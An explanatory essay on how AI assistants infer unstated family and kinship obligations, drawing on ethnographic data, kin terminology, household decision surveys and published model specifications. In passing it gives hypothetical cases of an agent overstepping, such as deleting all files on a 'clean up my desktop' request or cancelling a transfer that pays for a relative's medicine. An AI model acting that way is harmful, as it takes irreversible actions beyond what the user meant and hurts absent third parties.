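# How AI assistants should infer family and kinship norms when a request leaves obligations unstated

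## What does an assistant have to guess when a request involves family?

Many of the requests people make to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude involve parents, spouses, in-laws and other relatives. Every society has a kinship system, a set of rules about who counts as a relative and what relatives owe one another. These rules differ between societies, and even neighboring households may follow them differently. People seldom explain the rules when they ask for help, because their families take them for granted. An assistant therefore has to guess the unstated obligations, which are family duties or rights to make decisions that the request leaves out but that affect what a good answer would be.

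Suppose a user in Ghana writes: "My uncle says I can't take the job abroad. Write him a message telling him I'm going."

The request leaves open which uncle this is. He could be the mother's brother, the father's brother, an aunt's husband, or an older family friend, since many Ghanaians call older men "uncle" out of courtesy. He may have a recognised say in what the user does, perhaps because he paid the school fees, or he may only be giving his opinion. Someone may depend on the user's income, and a job abroad could bring that person more money but take away the only relative who drives them to the clinic. The user may want to keep the peace or may no longer care about that. The word "can't" is also unclear, and a good message would answer the objection the uncle actually made. He might be forbidding the move, warning that the contract looks like a fraud, or pointing out that nobody else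 can look after the grandmother.

Some of the difficulty comes from English, because languages group relatives differently. The English word "uncle" covers both the mother's brother and the father's brother. Twi, a language of Ghana's Akan peoples, calls the mother's brother *wɔfa* and uses the same word for the father's brother as for the father. A user who thinks in Twi but types in English loses this distinction.

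An assistant may have to guess how a family traces descent, the rule that assigns a person to a family line. Descent can run through the father (patrilineal), the mother (matrilineal) or both (bilateral). An Akan child in Ghana traditionally belongs to the mother's line, and the mother's brother may hold real authority over her children. Ewe families, also in Ghana, generally trace descent through the father. Knowing that a user is in Ghana therefore isn't enough to tell which rule the user's family follows.

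A residence rule is a expectation about where a couple will live after marrying, whether with or near the husband's kin, with or near the wife's kin, or in a new home. A bride who moves into her husband's parents' house is following one. The rule affects which relatives are nearby when somebody falls ill. Filial duty is what a family or society believes grown children owe their parents. A nurse who sends her mother part of her pay every month, and would be ashamed to stop, is acting on it.

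In a proxy request, one relative asks about a decision that belongs wholly or partly to another, as when a father asks for an email turning down his adult daughter's university place. The Ghanaian user seems to be an adult speaking for themselves. But in a household where relatives settle such moves together, those relatives would say the decision was partly theirs, so even whose decision it is depends on the family's norms.

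### Four separate inferences

The assistant may have to infer facts about the family, the norms its members hold, the user's attitude to those norms, and the law that applies. A mistake about any one of these can lead it to write the wrong message.

Facts are the simplest of the four, but cultural knowledge can't supply them. A model that understood Akan kinship as well as an anthropologist would still go wrong if this uncle turned out to be a neighbour. Norms are harder to pin down, partly because relatives disagree about them. The uncle may think he has a veto, while the user's mother may think he lost it when he moved to Kumasi and stopped contributing.

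The assistant also has to guess how the user feels about the family's norm. People can know a norm and accept it, resent it, or accept it in general but make an exception for this one job. The user wrote "telling him", not "asking him", which suggests the decision is settled. The assistant still has to guess the tone, since someone who has firmly decided to go may want the uncle's blessing before the flight. If it drafted a humble request for permission, it would be overruling the user, even if it had read the family's norms correctly.

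Ghana's 1992 constitution protects the right to leave the country, and an adult doesn't need an uncle's consent to accept a job. The legal position is different if the user is sixteen. Law and norms are poor guides to each other. An uncle with no legal power may still be able to make the user unwelcome at family funerals for years, but even great customary standing doesn't give him the right to lock away an adult's passport.

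A cultural cue is anything in a conversation that hints at the user's family norms, such as the language, a named country, a personal name or a kin term. A named country also hints at which laws apply. An assistant can infer very little from these cues about the facts of one household, and almost nothing about whether the user wants to avoid family conflict. Those are also the easiest things to ask about, because the user can usually answer in a line. Norms are more awkward to ask about, since people may never have had to put them into words.

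### How often the problem arises

People often ask AI assistants for help with their personal lives, though estimates vary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of sampled Claude conversations sought such guidance, and that 12% of those were about relationships. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), which recounts reporting by The New York Times, says the document put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, with nearly half of those about relationships and other interpersonal problems.

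Multiplying these figures gives roughly 0.7% of conversations for one product and 7% for the other. Some of the tenfold gap may come from definitions. Anthropic counted only people asking what they themselves should do, which might well exclude the uncle request, since it asks for a piece of writing. Neither figure separates family from romance or friendship. Still, conversational AI now reaches more than a billion people a month, so even a small fraction of their conversations would amount to a very large number of family requests.

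### Where an assistant's defaults come from

The assistant can't write the message neutrally, so it has to make choices the user left open. It has to pick a greeting, such as "Uncle", "Dear Uncle Kwame" or "Hi", and decide whether to give reasons. "I've accepted the job and I leave in March" treats the matter as closed, while "I wanted you to hear this from me first" implies affection and a duty to inform.

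A model could ask for the missing information. But language models rarely ask clarifying questions, and when a question is underspecified they tend to fill in what is missing and commit to an answer, according to earlier research cited in *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). They fill the gap with a default profile, which is the set of norms a model expresses when nobody has named a society. This profile has several sources.

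An assistant's guesses about family start with its training text. A language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of human writing. If most people in that writing treat a career as a personal matter, the model's most likely message to an uncle will do the same. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published description of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training. Which people's concepts it draws on depends on who wrote that text.

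Developers then train the model further on judgements of its answers. Human raters may compare two replies and pick the better one, or another model may grade them. Anthropic, for instance, tried to improve relationship advice by having Claude write two responses to each invented scenario while a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. Graders differ in what they consider polite. One who likes a brisk note to an uncle and one who finds it rude will push the model in different directions, even if neither has thought about kinship.

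Written rules also shape the defaults, through training and as a standard for judging answers. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to "background desiderata", standards the user would want an answer to meet but might not mention even when describing their goals. Their example is a programmer who does not want the model to switch to another coding language. Family obligations can go unstated in the same way, but an assistant may have less evidence of them than of the programmer's language, which it can see in the file.

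They also want Claude to respect the user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". One of the main differences between kinship systems is how far that purview extends, and the phrase leaves the model to judge this. The same document separates principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, whose interests it should weigh. The uncle and the grandmother are both third parties under that scheme, though the uncle may see himself as closer to a principal.

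OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 revision, OpenAI said it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The revision added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When the uncle's norms differ from the user's, the assistant still has to decide whose are relevant.

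In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally, and also any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An overly literal model would write the uncle a curt announcement because the user said "telling". A model that privately decides what the user wants would soften the announcement into a plea because it assumes that Ghanaians respect their elders.

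A company that builds a product on a model can also influence its answers after training by adding a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A bank's assistant in Accra and a therapy app in California could run on the same model and handle the request about the uncle quite differently.

Some assistants also store memories of earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, summarises the revised Model Spec's section on these memories. Models should keep what the user said separate from what they inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. Suppose the user had asked last month for a very respectful birthday letter to this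 uncle, and the assistant had inferred and stored the note "defers to elders". Even if the note were accurate, it would not justify changing "telling him" to "asking him". These rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully follow them.

### Advice, drafts and actions

The same family problem can reach an assistant as several kinds of task, and a wrong guess does more harm in some than in others. Cheng and colleagues sort personal requests by what the user hands over, which may be a judgement ("Is my uncle being unfair?"), a decision ("Should I take the job?") or the writing of a message ("Write him a message"). They call the last of these ghost-writing, in which the model determines both what to say and how to say it. They distinguish it from editing, where users bring a draft that already contains the substance.

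The contrast between editing a draft and ghost-writing is especially useful for family matters, because a user's own draft supplies much of the missing information, such as the form of address, the degree of warmth, and whether to give an uncle reasons. A bare request to write the message supplies almost none. In the two public collections of chats that Cheng and colleagues analysed, ghost-writing made up 56% of personal writing requests in one and 52% in the other.

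Users can check advice against what they know of their family before acting on it. They can also read a draft before sending it, which gives them some protection, but less when they are furious and can send it immediately. OpenAI's example, in the text Mowshowitz quotes, is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The assistant may mention that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

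In an agentic task, the assistant itself sends the message from the user's account, books the flight or moves the money, and its guess may take effect before anyone checks it. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Backups can restore files, but the user can't take back a blunt message once an uncle has read it, and the uncle may have phoned the rest of the family by evening.

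KIberblick describes an example from the revised Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. That works because a changed account number is a visible warning. Suppose the Ghanaian user adds, "and cancel my monthly transfers so I can pay the recruitment agency." One of the transfers goes to a cousin, who uses it to buy the grandmother's medicine. The account number hasn't changed, the instruction is clear, and nothing on the screen shows that the payment is an obligation.

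OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise. But Mowshowitz notes, with some regret, that the revision moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects down to a level that users can override. The user can therefore waive that protection even though the grandmother, who would go without the medicine, is not in the conversation.

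## How do kinship systems differ in who owes what to whom?

An uncle's claim on a young worker's wages usually rests on several rules, including those of descent, residence and inheritance. Inheritance rules determine who can offer a house or a field as a reward for loyalty. These rules fairly often follow different family lines, but some combinations are far more common than others.

In patrilineal societies, couples mostly live with or near the husband's kin and parents favour sons when they pass on property, according to *A rapid decline in gender bias relates to changes in subsistence practices* (2025). *A hypothesis on the origins of the communal family system* describes a household cycle in which all the sons marry and bring their wives into the parental home, while the daughters marry out and inherit nothing. When the father dies, or soon afterwards, the sons divide the property equally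 and each tries to build an extended household of his own. The father has authority over his grown sons partly because he controls the property they expect to inherit. Parents look to their sons for support in old age, though the sons' wives often do the nursing. A new wife arrives with no allies in the house, and her standing tends to rise once she has a son and again when she becomes a mother-in-law.

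In matrilineal societies, a man tends to pass property and titles to his sister's sons, and the family home and land usually go from mother to daughter, as *Communal breeding promotes a matrilineal social system where husband and wife live apart* describes. Men may still hold considerable authority, but more as brothers and uncles than as husbands and fathers. A husband who moves in with his wife's kin can remain something of a guest, while she has her mother and sisters nearby to mind the children or take her side. An old man may depend on his sister's children as much as on his own. Ethnographers often report that women have more autonomy under matriliny, but whether they make more of the household's decisions is a separate question that surveys can measure.

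Bilateral descent creates no lineage that could own land or discipline its members, because each person counts relatives on both parents' sides and only full siblings have exactly the same set. Where couples also set up a new home, they generally run their own affairs. The drawback is that when a parent later needs care, there is no rule for which child should provide it, so the siblings have to work it out among themselves.

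There are many exceptions. *A rapid decline in gender bias* mentions some patrilineal Tibetan societies in which parents invest more in daughters than in sons. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* (2024) describes one cluster of societies in which a man's goods go to his sister's sons but couples live with the husband's kin. A boy there grows up among his father's relatives but expects to inherit from his mother's brother, who may live elsewhere.

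Archaeologists have made the mistake of inferring a society's descent rule from its residence rule. Several studies of ancient DNA found closely related men at Neolithic and Bronze Age European sites and concluded that these societies were both patrilocal and patrilineal. Guyon, Heyer and Chaix (2025), in *Was descent in Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe patrilineal or bilateral?*, simulated the genetic patterns that different kinship systems would produce. Most of the sites fitted patrilocal residence, but the data did not support the claim of patrilineal descent. An assistant would make the same mistake if it learned that a user lives with her husband's parents and assumed that his lineage owns the house.

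### How common each rule is

The standard source for counts is the *Ethnographic Atlas*, which the anthropologist George Peter Murdock compiled from published ethnographies. The current edition, *Society set Murdock et al. 1999 'Ethnographic Atlas'* (Murdock, Textor and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,291 societies. D-PLACE, an online database of cultures and languages, publishes the totals in *Descent* and *Marital residence with kin*. The table combines the smaller categories.

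| Rule | Societies | Share of those coded |
|---|---|---|
| **Descent** | | |
| Patrilineal | 590 | 46% |
| Bilateral | 362 | 28% |
| Matrilineal | 160 | 13% |
| Mixed and other forms | 162 | 13% |
| **Residence after marriage** | | |
| With or near the husband's kin | 797 | 63% |
| With either side's kin | 227 | 18% |
| With or near the wife's kin | 103 | 8% |
| In a new home | 62 | 5% |
| With the husband's mother's brother or his matrilineal kin | 54 | 4% |
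| Other | 24 | 2% |

Setting up a new home after marriage, which many Americans and northern Europeans consider normal, is the rule in about one society in twenty. The share of people may differ, because the Atlas counts a band of a few hundred foragers and the Han Chinese as one society each. It also covers Africa and western North America best.

Some of the codings are less reliable than they look. According to D-PLACE's *Cognatic kin groups*, coders entered one form of bilateral descent when an ethnographer had reported no lineages or similar groups, so a few of the 362 bilateral societies may be labelled that way only because the ethnographer didn't ask about such groups. A single code also oversimplifies residence. In *Kinship Trouble*, a review of kinship research across anthropology, archaeology and genetics, Cveček, Raghavan and Bickle (2026) advise treating residence rules as tendencies,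 since where people live varies within a society and over a person's life. They add that societies with the same descent rule can differ considerably in their gender norms.

### Who can claim a wage, and who has a say in a marriage

Among the matrilineal Akan of Ghana, a man may leave his property to his sister's son, so he could expect help from that nephew, including money for lineage expenses such as funerals. A father names his child and often pays for schooling, which gives him a more personal claim on the child. When an Akan woman marries, the suitor's family brings drinks to her relatives, and both her father and the senior members of her mother's lineage expect a say.

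Under a 1985 Ghanaian law, when someone dies without a will, the surviving spouse and children now receive most of what that person had earned, although the law doesn't cover lineage property. A nephew therefore has less to gain by deferring to his uncle than older ethnographies suggest, but his uncle may still expect him to defer.

The Minangkabau of West Sumatra, Indonesia, are matrilineal and Muslim. Houses and rice land pass from mothers to daughters, and young men have long left home to earn a living. The money they sent back traditionally helped their mothers and sisters, though a married man's wife and children now often come first. The mother's brother, the *mamak*, helps arrange his niece's marriage, but Islamic law requires her father or another male relative on his side to act as her guardian at the wedding. If a Minangkabau woman tells an assistant that "the family" has agreed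 to her marriage, she could mean her *mamak*, her guardian, or both.

India has contrasts nearly as large, even though its Hindus largely share one body of family law. *Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) describes the usual Hindu rules in the north. People marry within their caste but outside their *gotra*, a group who believe they share an ancestor. They also marry outside their village, because neighbours of the same caste often belong to the same gotra. All five language models in the study missed this village restriction. But in many southern castes, a woman may marry her mother's brother or a cross-cousin (the child of her mother's brother or father's sister).

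These marriage rules change a wife's position even where both regions are patrilineal. A northern bride typically moves to a village of strangers. A southern bride who marries her mother's brother has her grandmother as a mother-in-law, and one who marries her father's sister's son has her aunt. She can still be miserable, but her parents will hear about it and have some standing to object.

In a north Indian joint household, parents traditionally expect a working son to put his pay into a common budget. They expect much less from a married daughter, whose earnings are considered her husband's family's money, and some parents are embarrassed to accept money from her. The father, his brothers and the grandparents discuss a marriage. In much of the south, sons also support their parents, but the mother's brother has a more prominent role. A Tamil uncle brings gifts to his niece's puberty ceremony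 and her wedding, and in some families he expects her parents to offer her in marriage to him or his son before they look elsewhere. The label "southern" is also too coarse, since the Nayars of Kerala were matrilineal.

The traditional Han Chinese family followed the patrilineal cycle closely. Sons, married or not, paid their earnings into a household fund until the brothers formally divided the property. Each son then owed his parents a share of their support. Parents chose their children's spouses with the support of the father's senior kin. A daughter's wages belonged to her parents until she married, and then to her husband's household. This system depended on sons, but under China's one-child policy millions of couples had only a daughter. Many of them now look to her for the help they would once have expected from a son and his wife.

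Family obligations can be strong under bilateral descent, as they are in Filipino families. Relatives on both sides count, and a grown child who finds work often helps the parents and pays for younger siblings' schooling. Before a wedding, the groom's family traditionally visits the bride's parents to ask for their agreement. English families are also bilateral and would have the same entry for descent in the Atlas, but most English people would be surprised if a father asked his daughter for a third of her salary to educate her brother.

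### What "uncle" and "cousin" leave out

Many languages, including Twi, have separate words for the relatives English calls "uncle". Many also distinguish between kinds of "cousin", often because families expect different things of each. The Mandarin and Tamil terms below are the ones a man would use.

| Relative | English | Mandarin | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's elder brother | uncle | *bóbo* | *periyappa* ("big father") |
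| Father's younger brother | uncle | *shūshu* | *chithappa* ("little father") |
| Mother's brother | uncle | *jiùjiu* | *maama* |
| Father's brother's son | cousin | *táng* brother | brother |
| Mother's brother's son | cousin | *biǎo* brother | *machan* (also "brother-in-law") |

In Mandarin, *táng* cousins belong to the speaker's patrilineage and normally share the speaker's surname and ancestral graves, while *biǎo* cousins do not. Tamil terms depend on who can marry whom. The father's brother's children count as siblings, so marrying one would be incest, whereas a *machan* is someone whose sister the speaker could marry. *Maama* can also mean father-in-law.

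Suppose a user writes in English, "My parents want me to marry my cousin." A Tamil Hindu almost certainly means a cross-cousin, and the proposal may be quite ordinary. A Pakistani Muslim could well mean the father's brother's son, a common match in Pakistan that the Tamil family would find shocking. A Hindu from Uttar Pradesh would be describing a breach of local rules and probably a serious family crisis.

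The Iroquois terms that started the study of kinship in the nineteenth century work partly like the Tamil ones. Cveček and colleagues note that the same word covers the father and the father's brother, while the mother's brother has a separate word. This might suggest that people who call an uncle "father" owe him what they owe a father. Murdock and many others argued more broadly that a society's kin terms reflect its rules of descent, marriage and residence.

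Passmore and Jordan (2020), in *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology*, tested 18 theories linking kinship terms to social rules in 176 societies from three language families (Austronesian, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan). They used family trees of the languages to check whether terms and rules had changed together or had merely been inherited from a common ancestor. Only 19 of their 57 tests supported a link, and no theory held in all three families. If a user types *jiùjiu*, the term identifies the man as the mother's brother, but it gives an assistant much weaker grounds for concluding what he and his sister's child owe each other.

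### Measuring how tightly kinship binds people

Some researchers have tried to reduce all this variety to a single number. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, built a kinship intensity index from five features recorded in the Atlas:

- a preference for marrying cousins
- marriage of one man to several wives
- extended families living together
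- descent through one line only, whether the mother's or the father's
- clans that live in one place, or communities whose members marry each other

They put each feature on a common scale and averaged the features for each society. They then used language relationships to extend the scores to 7,651 present-day populations, and weighted the populations by size to get a score for each country.

People in countries with more intensive kinship, as measured by the index, tend to be less individualistic, put more weight on obedience and tradition, and trust strangers less relative to people they know. Of 34 correlations between kinship measures and psychological outcomes across countries, 33 were in the direction the theory predicted. Similar patterns appear within countries. In Italian provinces, a doubling of the cousin-marriage rate went with about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people,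 against an average of 28.

The economist Benjamin Enke found a similar pattern in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019). His index of kinship tightness draws on Atlas records of extended households, residence after marriage, lineages and local clans. People whose ancestors lived in tight kinship systems tend to trust their own group more relative to outsiders, and to give more moral weight to group loyalty and less to rules that apply to everyone. The agreement between the two projects is reassuring, but both rely on the Atlas, so any errors in it would affect both.

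Schulz and colleagues think the medieval Western Church explains part of the pattern. They argue that it broke up Europe's clans by banning cousin marriage and encouraging couples to set up their own homes, and that people raised in small families became more individualistic. They concede that they cannot firmly establish cause without a natural experiment. Their best evidence compares children of immigrants who grew up in the same European country but whose mothers came from different countries. When the mother's country of origin scored one standard deviation higher on the index, the children's attitudes differed by 8 to 12% of a standard deviation. This comparison removes the effect of the country the children live in, but it can't separate family rules from everything else that parents pass on.

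The historical part of the argument has been challenged more. Neighbouring societies, and those with a common ancestor, resemble each other in many ways, so treating them as independent cases can make a coincidence look like a general rule. *Neighbours and relatives* found that this could often explain published correlations that researchers had interpreted as causal. In *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, Passmore and Watts retested the link between Church exposure and kinship across 148 nations. At first, each extra century under the Western Church was associated with a drop of 0.23 standard deviations in kinship intensity, close to the original result. When they controlled for how closely the nations' languages were related, the drop shrank to 0.06.

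Passmore and Watts suggest that causation may also have run the other way, with rulers adopting the Church's marriage rules where families were already loosely organised. Their reanalysis leaves open how kinship affects attitudes today. A follow-up by the researchers who created the index, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Kin-based institutions and economic development* (2022), linked more intensive kinship to lower economic development, even when comparing places near a boundary. Comparing nearby places rules out many differences in climate and geography, but groups on either side of a boundary can differ in more than kinship.

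An assistant would gain little from these indexes even if the causal story were right. If attitudes in two groups follow bell curves with averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart, as with the immigrants' children, the curves overlap by about 96%. The kinship intensity index also scores descent through the father's line and the mother's line the same, so a high score doesn't show whether to consult the father's brother or the mother's. A low score isn't a mark of progress, either. Jonathan Beauchamp, who helped create the index, stressed in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that there are trade-offs, and that tight families come with a financial safety net.

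### Can old ethnographies and a Western word describe other people's families?

The average observation in the Atlas dates from around 1900. Each entry depends on a few ethnographers at most, typically European men, and the British anthropologist Edmund Leach dismissed the Atlas in 1964 as "tabulated nonsense". Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021) tested this criticism in *Tabulated Nonsense?*. They matched 317 Atlas societies by language to about 790,000 descendants in 43 countries who had answered household surveys between 1986 and 2016, and checked whether the Atlas codings predicted their answers.

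The Atlas's historical records mostly did predict present-day practices, but often only slightly. A one-standard-deviation increase in historical patrilocality raised the chance that a woman lived patrilocally by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 6.7%. For marriages with several wives, the increase was 2.1 points, from an average of 29%. Historical records of weaning age had no detectable link with how long mothers breastfeed now. The authors regard these figures as a lower bound on the Atlas's accuracy, since societies have changed in the meantime. That is a fair defence of the ethnographers, but an assistant needs to know about families now, so it doesn't matter whether a coding was wrong in 1900 or has since gone out of date. The test also didn't cover descent, inheritance or consent to marriage, because the surveys had no matching questions.

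The American anthropologist David Schneider raised a deeper objection in 1984, urging colleagues to give up the study of kinship altogether. Schneider argued that they had assumed everyone shared the Western belief that blood ties are special and binding. The evidence included Schneider's own fieldwork on Yap, an island in Micronesia. Schneider had first described a relationship there as that of father and son, but later decided that it depended on the younger man's work on the land and his care for the older one. If the younger man neglected these, he could lose his place.

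Marshall Sahlins, another American anthropologist, agreed that birth doesn't define kinship but thought the category worth keeping. Sahlins defined kin as people who take part in one another's existence, and called this "mutuality of being". People can become kin in this sense through birth, adoption, sharing food or a house, or milk kinship, in which a woman becomes kin to another family's child by nursing it. Critics can fairly object that the definition might be broad enough to include close friends. Those who think reproduction matters more add that adoption usually copies a relationship people already know from birth.

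Sahlins's account fits many obligations that a family tree would miss. A woman may owe more to the neighbour who raised her than to an uncle she has met twice, and she may call both of them "uncle". Cveček and colleagues point out that kinship can also involve exclusion, neglect and violence, and that people break kinship ties, willingly or not. A man who threw his son out at sixteen is still the son's father in the Atlas's terms and in most legal records, but the son's other relatives may agree that the father has lost any claim on his son's wages.

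## Does a society's kinship system predict who decides in a given household?

On the evidence so far, a society's kinship system only weakly predicts who decides in a given household. An assistant that correctly identified a user's kinship system would know who is supposed to have a say in a decision, but it could easily be wrong about who actually does in that user's home.

### How surveys measure who decides

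Most international figures on who makes household decisions come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), national household surveys run in more than 90 countries since 1984. Interviewers ask married women aged 15 to 49 who usually makes decisions about their own health care, large household purchases, and visits to family or relatives. The DHS Program's *Participation in Decision Making* defines a woman as taking part in a decision if she makes it alone or jointly with her husband.

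These questions don't cover a child's marriage, a job abroad or a claim on somebody's wages, all of which an assistant would want to know about. A woman who answers "someone else" could mean her mother-in-law or her mother's brother. Interviewers also don't ask unmarried women, widows or women over 49, many of whom are mothers-in-law. This gap is serious in a country like Ghana, where women head 37% of households, according to the Ghana Statistical Service's *Ghana Demographic and Health Survey 2022* (2023).

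In the same Ghanaian survey, 77% of married women had a say in visits to their families, 76% in their own health care and 68% in major household decisions, according to the radio station Dreamz FM. About 56% had a say in all three. The share with a say in all three was 71% in India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 and a little under half in Malawi's 2015–16 survey. Most Indian families are patrilineal, Ghana has large patrilineal and matrilineal groups, and the peoples of central and southern Malawi are mainly matrilineal. This ranking is the opposite of what we would expect if matrilineal descent gave wives their say. But the countries also differ in wealth, schooling and much else, so the ranking can't show that descent has no effect.

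### Husbands and wives give different answers

In some surveys, interviewers also ask husbands the same question separately. *Taking Power* (Annan, Donald and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of 71,274 couples in 23 African countries about who decides on large purchases. Averaged across countries, 47.5% of couples disagreed. The table groups the answers by whether the wife has any say, alone or jointly.

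| | Husband says she has a say | Husband says he decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife says she has a say** | 38% | 19% |
| **Wife says he decides** | 18% | 25% |

About 57% of wives and 56% of husbands reported that the wife had a say, but these similar averages don't show whether spouses in the same couple agreed. Some couples disagreed about whether the wife had a say. In the remaining disagreements, both spouses said she did but differed on whether she decided alone.

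Some of the disagreement between spouses about who decides comes from what they mean by deciding. In a study of 421 Filipino farming couples in the World Bank's *Why do spouses disagree about who makes household decisions?*, spouses disagreed about half the time. When they had to name one person with the final word if they differed, 80% gave the same name. Wives seem to have counted being consulted as deciding, while husbands counted only the final word. Survey wording could therefore shift the results considerably, and some versions of the question use the phrase "final say", as in Data for Impact's *Participation of women in household decision making index*.

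In Bangladesh, secrecy may be part of the explanation. Ambler, Doss and colleagues report in *Making sense of why spouses disagree in household surveys* that wives claimed a role in decisions and property much more often than their husbands acknowledged it. The gap was widest for the assets that are easiest to hide, which suggests that some wives own things their husbands don't know about. Secrecy seems a less likely explanation in the Philippines, where couples agreed less about the activities they both took part in. Each explanation could be right in its own country. In Nepal, where couples often live with extended families, Ambler and colleagues found that people also disagreed about the roles of other relatives.

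An assistant usually has only one spouse's account. A user who writes "my husband decides about money" may mean that the couple talk it over and he makes the final decision, or that the user finds out afterwards.

### Women's say in Africa's matrilineal belt

A fairer test of descent compares peoples who live side by side. The matrilineal belt, a band of matrilineal societies, crosses central Africa from Gabon and Angola to Malawi and Mozambique, and many of these societies have patrilineal neighbours. In *Kinship Structure and the Family*, Lowes (2022) matched DHS interviews in 14 countries to a map of ethnic homelands and to the descent rules in the *Ethnographic Atlas*, then compared women living within 100 kilometres of a border between a matrilineal group and a patrilineal one. Climate and soil change gradually across such a border, so if women's answers change abruptly where the descent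 rule does, descent is a likely cause, unless the neighbours also differ abruptly in some other way.

Lowes scored each decision 1 if the husband or another person makes it, 2 if the couple make it together and 3 if the woman makes it alone. The index averages the three usual decisions and a fourth, how to spend the woman's own earnings. The average near the borders was 1.69, and women on the matrilineal side scored 0.04 to 0.08 higher, depending on the controls Lowes used. A rise of 0.08 is equivalent to 8 in every 100 women moving up one step on all four decisions, say from "he decides" to "we decide", while the rest stay the same.

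Even this small effect shrank to about zero when Lowes widened the band around the borders, and it did not appear in the full sample of 328,000 women. But matrilineal women had more say over visits to family at every distance Lowes tried, from 50 to 300 kilometres. That fits the theory, because a matrilineal woman's children belong to her own lineage, so her relatives have reason to stay close to her.

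Other outcomes changed more. Near the borders, about 12% of women had suffered an injury from domestic violence, and living on the matrilineal side lowered that figure by 2 to 3 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. Girls had 0.28 fewer years of schooling than boys on the patrilineal side, a gap that nearly closed on the matrilineal side, though matrilineal children had slightly less schooling overall.

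Lowes classed women by the homeland they lived in, so a patrilineal family that had moved across the border counted as matrilineal. Such errors probably make the estimates too small. The findings also fit what anthropologists report of the Mosuo of southwest China, who share a language and customs but have both matrilineal and patrilineal communities. Women in the matrilineal communities generally have more autonomy and more control of resources, according to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS. Since both kinds of community are Mosuo, knowing a family's ethnic group isn't always enough to infer even its descent rule.

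Matrilineal descent does not mean rule by women. Even with 0.08 added, the average score near the borders stays well below 2, the score for a couple who decide everything together. Some authority over a wife may also shift from her husband to her brother, which the index can't detect because a decision made by either man scores 1. Matriliny does make a difference to women, however. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology calls it a misunderstanding to see matriliny as merely another way of organising male authority, and Lowes's findings on violence and schooling support the entry.

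Lowes also recruited 320 married couples in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo near the edge of the belt. In a game where spouses could put money into a shared pot, people from matrilineal groups contributed less than people from patrilineal ones. The difference was greatest among women who could hide how much money they had. When women played with a male stranger instead of their husband, matrilineal women no longer reacted more strongly than patrilineal women to the chance to hide money.

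In 28% of the Kananga marriages, one spouse came from a matrilineal group and the other from a patrilineal one. Under their own rules, both families can claim the children if the mother is the matrilineal spouse, and neither can if the father is. An assistant that knew both spouses' ethnic groups still couldn't tell what such a couple had worked out.

### Paying to hide money from relatives

Surveys of who decides don't record how people feel about what they owe. *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2015) describes an experiment on this in 26 farming villages in western Kenya. Each villager privately received either 80 or 180 shillings and chose how much to invest. A coin toss then either multiplied the invested money by five or wiped it out. Some villagers could keep their results secret, while others had to announce to everyone present how much they had invested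 and whether it had paid off. Nobody had to reveal how much they had kept, so a person with 180 shillings could pass for someone with 80 by investing no more than 80.

A woman who made herself look poorer by investing 80 shillings instead of 100 gave up 30 shillings of expected earnings, because each shilling invested returned 2.5 on average. Women with the larger sum were still about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 or less if their results would be public. The difference was 42 points when close relatives were attending. A husband's presence made no detectable difference, and men showed no such pattern.

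Jakiela and Ozier let another group buy their way out of the announcement, at a random price between 10 and 60 shillings. Of the 627 people who could afford the price, 190 (30%) paid it, giving up 15% of their earnings on average. From all these choices, the researchers estimated that women acted as if others would take a "kin tax" of about 4% of any visible income, or about 8% if close kin were present. Shyness doesn't seem to explain these choices, since villagers could have a member of the research team make the announcement for them.

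The money was a windfall, and people may guard their wages differently. Still, 90% of these villagers had given something to another household in the previous three months. They took the obligation to share seriously, but many would still pay to avoid some of it. An assistant could describe this norm accurately and still be wrong to assume that the user wants help following it.

People may also hide money so that they can choose whom to help. In *Altruism, Insurance, and Costly Solidarity Commitments*, Barrett, Nourani and colleagues gave households in rural Ghana cash every other month for a year, sometimes publicly and sometimes privately. Their results fit a model in which people with a hidden windfall can direct more of their giving to those who are worse off. A user who asks how to keep a bonus quiet may want to refuse everyone, or to send it to a widowed sister before a more insistent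 cousin asks for it.

### How little a country's average says about one user

Two papers found that people's values vary more within countries than between them. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values such as individualism and deference to authority, and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found that country typically accounted for only about 2% to 12% of the variation in what people consider important in life.

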